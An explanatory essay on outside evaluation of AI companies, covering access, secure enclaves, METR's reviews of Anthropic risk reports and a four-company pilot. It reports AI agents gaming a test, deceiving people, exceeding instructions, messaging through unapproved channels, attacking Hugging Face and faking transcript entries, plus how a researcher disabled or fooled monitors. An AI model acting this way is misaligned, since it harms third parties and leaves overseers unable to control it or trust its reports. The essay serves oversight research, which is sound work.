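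Charnock and colleagues match their levels to phrases in the EU's code of practice, and call Level 1 "best practice". Yet even Level 1 allows more time than most evaluators had been getting. OpenAI and Anthropic had provided parts of Level 2 by giving the British and American government institutes filter scores and several versions of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

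A company can partly make up for limits on one kind of access by giving more of another. For example, access to word probabilities gives an evaluator steadier results from fewer runs, which saves time. But extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read it, and no document will reliably reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the risks of deeper access, and that Level 2 is "clearly within reach". Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Their accounts can expire automatically, logs can record what each evaluator opened, and contracts can include penalties for leaks. Other industries use such measures routinely, and AI companies already submit to some outside assessments that no law requires. To limit the burden on staff, a company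 can appoint one person to deal with the evaluators and use standard terms instead of negotiating each time.

This argument rests mostly on analogy, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely a leak is. A financial auditor's leak can be costly, but a company can't take back a copied model. Casper and colleagues' comparison of auditors with the company's own employees is better, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another and staff may carry more know-how to competitors than auditors would.

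### Evaluators have secrets too

If a company sees an evaluator's test questions, it may train on them, even by accident, and later scores will mean less. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use set notation to describe how the two sides' needs conflict. The company *M* and the evaluator *E* each have a set *P* of things they want to keep private and a set *R* of things they need from the other. They have a mutual privacy problem when each needs something the other wants to keep private, so that $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty. To test a misuse filter, for example, the evaluator may need the filter's design, while the company may need proof that the evaluator is following the agreed rules. The easiest way to prove this is to show the company the prompts, which the evaluator wants to keep private.

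Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI company could cheat without such sophisticated software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Secrecy about testing methods can also limit what evaluators find. After METR, then called ARC, tested an Anthropic model, the company wrote that it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that better access and information would give evaluators much of the same help, even if they sometimes had to rediscover what the company already knew.

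### What each protection leaves exposed

**On-site rooms and company devices** let evaluators examine almost anything without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose roughly 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site work but consider it unfeasible as a general system because governments would suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Companies can grant access voluntarily without waiting for a treaty. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

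Evaluators who work in a locked room can still remember what they saw. Working there may also expose their methods, because the company can record whatever happens on its devices. Evaluators must also be free to travel there and stay, which is harder for a lecturer during term than for a full-time tester.

Remote interfaces keep the weights on the company's servers and return only results. In one design, the evaluator writes a test using a mock model and the company runs it on the real one. With a flexible enough interface, evaluators could run white-box tests without being able to copy the model. But an evaluator with enough results can reconstruct what the company is trying to keep secret. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting companies object to particular requests and having someone settle disputes.

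Tlaie and Farrell add more ordinary dangers, such as an evaluator falling for a phishing email or storing a password carelessly. Evaluators also can't easily check whether a company has kept its promise not to store their prompts. Remote access is still probably the best option for university groups and small nonprofits, since it lets them work from their own offices.

Privacy-preserving computation is meant to protect both sides. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell judge it far from ready for modern language models. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove that its model passed a test without revealing the model, though nobody yet knows how well this works for the largest systems. The nonprofit OpenMined has had more success with secure enclaves, which are chips that encrypt everything in their memory so that even the owner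 of the computer can't read it.

OpenMined began with a simpler project in 2023, when it helped outside researchers study the French video platform Dailymotion. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the researchers wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it and let it run on the real data. The researchers found that the platform's algorithms didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But Dailymotion could have refused the question, and Beers and Toner note that owners had this veto in every deployment of OpenMined's system so far.

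The first enclave trial, in 2024, involved Anthropic and AISI but used none of their secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that it used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including just over one minute of computing time. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

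In November 2026 two evaluators used the method on a private model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that AVERI, a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts. In the full procedure, each side requests and checks a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software. Both sides then upload their material and approve each other's code. They can hide parts of the code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google never saw the prompts or the answers.

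The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the phrase "double-blind" suggests. Nobody outside Google could inspect all of its code, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and a Google service checked the fingerprint. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, though the paper discloses these weaknesses.

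Evaluators using an enclave can also test only what the company loads into it, so they would learn nothing about how staff handle alerts or about a wrong setting in the company's own monitoring. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review, which favours evaluators with lawyers and engineers. But if the process becomes routine, small groups may gain the most, because few companies would trust them with model weights.

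**Separated duties** mean that no single person has access to all the secret material. One evaluator might use the helpful-only model while a colleague studies the filter's thresholds, so a thief who steals one login gets access to only one of them. But each evaluator may also miss a problem that is obvious to someone who sees both. A team of three may be too small to divide the work.

Vetting through background checks and references can keep out some people who might steal or sell secrets, but it does much less to prevent carelessness. If the company does the vetting, it could also reject a critic and cite security as the reason.

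**Cooling-off periods** address a risk mentioned by Charnock and colleagues, that evaluators may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to the next. Someone who has seen one company's methods would wait some months before examining or joining a competitor, by which time the knowledge may be out of date. The wait doesn't prevent a leak in the meantime. A nonprofit with a single virologist would also have to turn down the next job, whereas a larger evaluator could send somebody else.

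### How METR keeps secrets

Under its policy, METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed, which only the staff on a project may see. The most restricted material includes what an unreleased model can do and which company made it. Researchers refer to each of these models by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those testing a model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens and about bets on prediction markets. It also tells them not to confirm that METR has no access to a model, because outsiders could then work out which ones it does have.

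The policy also restricts what staff may say about AI companies. They can make specific criticisms based on public information, but should avoid broad comparisons of what different companies' models can do, except in official communications. This keeps staff from hinting at secret models, but it also limits what some of the best-informed people in the field can say publicly.

In August 2026 METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier that year. In March a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app switched off the login check without warning, and the server was open to the internet for several days. An attacker got an agent's access key by asking for it, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR missed the theft because an AI company had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill,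 and because METR was used to heavy usage and strange error messages. Separation of duties limited the damage, since the key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones.

The second incident, in May, came closer to the companies' secrets. Attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. In the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of test records. The database was supposed to hold only non-sensitive material, but it also held some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR and its consultants found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

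METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a security lead and added spending alerts where it could. It published its account of the incidents voluntarily, after showing it to several AI companies and making minor wording changes. The incidents support the companies' caution about outside access but not the exclusion of evaluators, since METR believes no sensitive information leaked. They are more worrying for smaller groups, because METR put sensitive records in the wrong place even though it used codenames, siloed projects and outside security consultants.

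Containing the tested model is a separate problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests involving third-party environments.

### Dangerous findings are not trade secrets

Trade secrets and dangerous details need different treatment, though companies and evaluators often put both under the same confidentiality clause. A leaked trade secret harms the company, which can reasonably ask for secrecy until it launches the product or rivals catch up. Leaked biological details endanger the public if they help someone make a pathogen, and the company has no special right to decide who should know them.

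The two kinds of secret also need different delays before publication. A method of getting past a filter is dangerous for as long as it works on that company's models or anyone else's, but a correct answer about a pathogen stays dangerous even after the company repairs the filter. The 90-day embargo that software researchers use therefore makes no sense for such an answer.

Governments can use dangerous findings in ways that the public can't. The AI Security Institute, for example, uses them to inform officials or help developers strengthen their systems. The public may get an outline of the findings. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers built a tool for refining attacks and that Anthropic is using one of the results to improve its safeguards.

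Bucknall and colleagues suggest more secrecy for national security and less for other subjects. Charnock and colleagues would restrict documents on biological risks to evaluators with strong security, and redact hazardous details that aren't central to the result. Both ideas seem right, but they leave open who decides that a detail is hazardous.

### One finding, three recipients

Suppose a company has announced that its filter blocks 95% of dangerous biological requests. An evaluator discovers that the filter blocks only 60% when users put the requests in a certain form, and that some of the answers look useful. (The case and the numbers are invented.) The evaluator might divide up the finding like this:

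| Part of the finding | Public | Company | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks 60% of these requests | After the repair, or after 90 days at the latest | At once | At once |
| The form that gets through | Not while it works on any widely used model | At once | At once |
| The model's answers | Never | Enough examples to repair the filter | All of them, for its specialists |
| Which answers are correct | Only that some gave real help | Only how serious the problem is | In full |
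| The score at which the filter blocks a request | No, but the report states that something is missing | Already knows | If it needs the score to judge the repair |

The public needs the 60% figure because people have been relying on the 95%. Publishing it at once would tell attackers that the filter has a hole, so the company gets time to repair it first. The deadline keeps a slow repair from delaying publication indefinitely. If the filter still fails after 90 days, the evaluator can publish the figure without describing the form.

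The company needs the form to fix the filter. The government body also needs it, to warn other companies privately. Its specialists can also judge whether the answers would help a real attacker. Their marked copy of the answers, which separates the correct ones from the mistakes, is more dangerous than the answers alone. The company can repair its filter without that copy, so it shouldn't receive one.

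Readers can understand the result without the blocking score. The 60% figure is neither a trade secret nor a help to attackers once the filter works. The company might still argue that publishing the figure is dangerous, so someone else should decide. This could be the government body or the neutral intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues propose, which would see the whole evaluation and give each side the information it needs. Bucknall and colleagues admit that companies may resist because they would lose some control.

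## Outside reviews of company risk reports and the four-company pilot, October 2025 to May 2026

A company deciding whether a model is safe to use has to consider how it trained the model, what its staff let the model do, and how much misbehaviour its monitors would catch, as well as test scores. In a risk report, the developer uses this evidence to argue how large the risks from its models are. In 2025 METR began reviewing such reports for Anthropic. It mostly checked the company's reasoning and evidence, and ran few new tests for its reviews.

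According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An outside reviewer can read the unpublished material and at least tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusion.

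The drawback is that the company writes the argument, so it chooses which risks to discuss and which evidence to offer. METR distinguished its reviews from assessments in which the evaluator builds its own case about the risk, and said it wanted to see both. Reviewers also need claims specific enough to check. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

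### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's intentions and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. They rate the risk from models that were already on sale as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released an internal review and METR's review with the report.

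The report covered nine routes to disaster for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, such as poisoning the training data of future models or planting hidden weaknesses in code. Anthropic also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

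METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. On 20 August Anthropic sent a small METR team the unredacted draft, with its planned redactions marked. It later shared the draft internal review, samples from its tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that the model fell below one of its danger thresholds. METR could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel and ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

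METR agreed that the risk was low but objected mainly to the claim about hidden reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could have learned simple forms of misbehaviour so thoroughly that it no longer needed to write out any reasoning about them, so the monitors and Anthropic's tests might both miss them. METR considered this unlikely because the model was so limited. A draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in response to the draft.

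Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which covered Anthropic's data filtering, its training methods and the differences between model generations. METR found the redactions justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, but it did not publish the figure. METR then submitted its own review to Anthropic for approval under their non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic made no changes.

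### What METR took on trust

Early in the review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, called an assurance checklist. For example, METR wanted to assume that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities, and that nobody at the company knew of a tool or technique that made the model much more capable than METR had seen. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. OpenAI had completed a similar checklist for GPT-5.

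To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out a call for volunteers, and METR was free to contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. That gives the answers some support, but one employee at a company of that size can't know about everything on the list.

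At least one of Anthropic's first answers was wrong. METR had asked whether training put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic replied that the pressure was negligible. Such pressure matters because monitors read that reasoning, and a model penalised in training for writing about misbehaviour may learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

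The mistake seems to have come from miscommunication inside the company. The review was useful here, since Anthropic might not have noticed the mistake otherwise, but the case also shows that a company can give an incorrect assurance in good faith. METR asked for more detail in only five areas, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether closer questioning would have found errors in the other answers.

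METR also couldn't verify the estimates of computing power. Anthropic's case relied partly on the argument that a model built much like the previous one is unlikely to have startling new abilities. That argument would be weaker if the estimates were too low.

METR said its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review, because it had to assume good faith on many points. A dishonest company could, for instance, leave an awkward test out of the documents. Without access to the company's systems, METR would have had to guess that the test existed before it could ask about it. METR expected verification to become more important over time.

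### The reviews of March and May 2026

Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, six days after releasing the model. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report. In March, METR published reviews of both versions, so readers could see which two significant issues and six minor ones the revision had resolved.

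METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, and calls several of the supporting claims weak. METR's main worry was that Opus 4.6 could often tell when it was being tested, so good behaviour in tests was poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR also wanted Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%, and to test its monitoring by having people attack it.

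METR dropped or softened some objections because of what Anthropic told it privately. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR at first thought the report gave too little information about this. After Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. METR included this explanation in its review, but in another case it wrote only that "some information" from Anthropic had resolved its concern.

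Anthropic also admitted privately that a test of whether the model could secretly carry out a side task had problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

The May review dealt with the danger that AI might automate scientific research and so speed up the development of dangerous technology. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but finds that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

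The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer, including two who said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found nothing in them to suggest that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

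METR (2026) states that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field. METR had made a similar point in March. Evidence from public use isn't available before a model's release, when a warning would be most valuable.

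For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. It used these powers sparingly. In March METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how training had changed, and in May Anthropic removed nothing. METR said the veto existed because the process was still a pilot, and it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. However, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic still had a veto in October 2026. METR was at least free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have asked questions if no review had appeared.

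### Four companies in one assessment

METR wanted to do more than comment on companies' own reports. Its *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, sets out a plan to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Regular assessment fits METR's earlier argument that a model can be dangerous before its launch. Assessing the whole developer also suits monitoring and permissions, which belong to the company and apply to many models.

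The first attempt covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR negotiated agreements with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with help from the law firm Neal & Leroy. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to the most capable models it had internally, including their raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.

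METR then wrote a private report for each company and, in May, released a public report on all four. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve or block the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing about it or permitting it. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

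According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but did much worse at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

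METR told its supporters that the breadth and depth of this work let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. That seems a little generous, because some of the evidence still came from the companies' own statements, such as their claim that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable. However, METR could compare those statements with more evidence than in any single review, including its own tests of the models and information from four developers instead of one.

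### METR's account of the compromises

METR wrote in the report's summary that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and gave its reasons. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of some of its information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn without the public ever knowing it had taken part.

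The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It acknowledged that the companies had removed, without any note in the text, some interesting details that supported its main claims. Readers can rely on METR's word that nothing crucial is missing, but they can't tell how much was removed or which company it concerned.

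As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It then made small edits for accuracy and added some information the companies offered. This is the least troubling item on the list, because journalists and auditors do much the same to catch mistakes and the companies couldn't insist on any change.

The omissions are harder to assess. METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it said that this had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. A careful author would probably cut such claims about anybody, but to judge whether METR was fair, readers would need to know whether it cut weak flattering claims just as readily, and its account doesn't cover this.

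METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This may have been a greater loss to the public than any single omission. Readers learned that the quality of monitoring varied but got little help working out which company's was worst, so a company with poor monitoring had less reason to fear for its reputation. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received a separate report on each plant, and the reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants.

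METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It called the pilot an excellent step towards a form of assessment that others could repeat, and said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Its defence is partly persuasive. The companies had never agreed to anything like this before, and four competitors might not have joined a process they couldn't leave. The published conclusion also didn't flatter the companies, and METR itself described the compromises in the summary, where most readers would see them.

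### What silent exit does to the published record

Silent exit can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose 100 companies agree to an assessment on the pilot's terms, except that each gets its own public report. Thirty of them have a serious gap in their safeguards, and the evaluator finds 24 of the 30. (The numbers are invented and are not evidence about the four real companies.)

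Each company reads its private report before deciding whether to stay. If half of the 24 leave, the evaluator publishes 88 reports, of which 12 describe a serious gap. Readers see a problem in 13.6% of reports, although 24% of the reviews found one and 30% of the companies have one. More generally, if a share $q$ of the 24 companies leave, the share of bad results that readers see is

$$\frac{24(1-q)}{100-24q}$$

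| Companies that leave after a bad finding | Reports published | Reports of a serious gap | Share that readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 6 of 24 | 94 | 18 | 19.1% |
| 12 of 24 | 88 | 12 | 13.6% |
| 18 of 24 | 82 | 6 | 7.3% |
| All 24 | 76 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the industry appears to have no gaps. Six of the 76 remaining companies do have one, but the evaluator missed those gaps for reasons other than silent exit.

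Letting the evaluator publish the number of companies that left, without naming them, would prevent much of the damage. If 12 of 100 companies left, readers would know that the reviews had found a gap in at least 12 companies and at most 24. Naming the participants at the start would be better still, because everyone could see who had dropped out. But that would discourage companies from joining, and some might have good reasons to leave. For example, after attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026, a company could reasonably have withdrawn over security, without needing to keep its exit secret.

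With only four companies, percentages mean little. There is no evidence that a fifth company started the pilot and left, but the terms would have hidden it. A more likely problem is that an evaluator has a reason to be lenient until the company approves its disclosures, because the company can still withdraw. The earlier reviews of Anthropic had the opposite weakness, since Anthropic could block them but METR could tell people that they existed.

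### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. This was the first embedded assessment, in which an outsider works within the company with access to its internal systems. An Anthropic employee had proposed it separately from the four-company pilot. The researcher discovered several novel vulnerabilities, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications.

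The researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because they have to plan in writing and the monitors can read what they write. If the monitors could have read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. So the safeguards depended heavily on models continuing to reason in readable text, the same condition that Anthropic had first described too confidently in its answers to METR in 2025.

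METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, published two weeks before the results of this exercise, had recommended attacking Anthropic's monitoring. The reviewers could not find the weaknesses themselves because they were working from documents and answers to questions. METR first discussed some of the findings publicly in the Frontier Risk Report in May.

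## The Hugging Face investigation, the pledges and the dismissals, July to October 2026

In May 2026 METR warned that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small operation of their own without anyone knowing. Two months later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started these agents itself, so the incident didn't quite match METR's warning, but the company didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

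### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal OpenAI model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had switched off for the test.

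ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the store where they downloaded software packages.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and the next day the agents were running their own code on the company's servers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before the investigation, says they wanted to steal test solutions. After studying the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that they mainly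 wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flags, so they could have submitted them at the start.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. METR took no fee, though the team used about $400,000 in free credits to analyse the data with OpenAI's models.

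The agreement listed seven questions for the team to answer. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That was a reasonable question, and the high share of impossible tasks suggests that the test did contribute.

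OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. The team also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure data directly, so it had to ask for each dataset.

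The return visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team wrote in a draft that its data might be incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The team then picked 100 messages at random and checked whether its transcripts included the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that they covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Evaluators can do this kind of check without searching a company's systems, and it is much better than accepting the company's word that nothing is missing.

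The agreement left out several large subjects:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate
- how training had produced the behaviour
- the unapproved message boards that agents had been using in training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the agreed period ended on 13 July

The outside investigators therefore did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, although they were investigating a failure of them. OpenAI's own assessment is in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication, and its investigation did not include checking the report's claims.

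### How far the findings can be trusted

The finding that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack is well supported, because the team could match messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The team's account of why particular agents acted as they did is less certain. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) long, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

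These AI assistants made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. For example, one assistant's summary didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. METR warns that such summaries may have made the agents look more honest, or better coordinated, than they were. METR also couldn't rule out that its assistants had lied.

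The attacking agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, which showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another. All the fakes the team found were small, obvious experiments. The team looked for subtler ones and found none, but it might not have been able to detect a good enough fake.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, which is relevant to whether other models might behave the same way. The report opens with a statement that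 OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

METR also wrote that it had been "consciously aware" that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

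In a 9 September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability". It asked whether the company had restricted any information for the audit and requested answers by 24 September.

### The case against testing only finished models

In May, before the incident, Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argued that evaluators need access to models' internal workings, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

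Apollo Research also wants outsiders to assess training runs. It argues that understanding how a model comes to scheme (to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes) takes different skills from building products, and that a specialist group could apply those skills at several companies. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training than an outsider could learn.

The Hugging Face incident supports this argument more simply, because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Evaluators invited to test OpenAI's next product wouldn't have received it. Even with a copy, they might have seen nothing unusual, because the attack grew out of many agents sharing one package store inside OpenAI. Evaluators who access a model from outside don't normally recreate those conditions.

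Access to internal systems does not guarantee that evaluators will notice an attack, since OpenAI's own staff had access and missed this one. But there were earlier signs. Agents had been setting up unapproved message boards since at least May, and an outsider reading training records in June would have had a fair chance of noticing them.

### Three promises in September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treated the incident as a warning to every leading AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that each company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" and called on governments to require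 its competitors to do the same.

The essay compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, though, and a bank can't end the arrangement when it dislikes their findings.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the promise as "employee level" access for outside researchers. Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's promise as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement. They also report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for the idea.

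OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent oversight at board level. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

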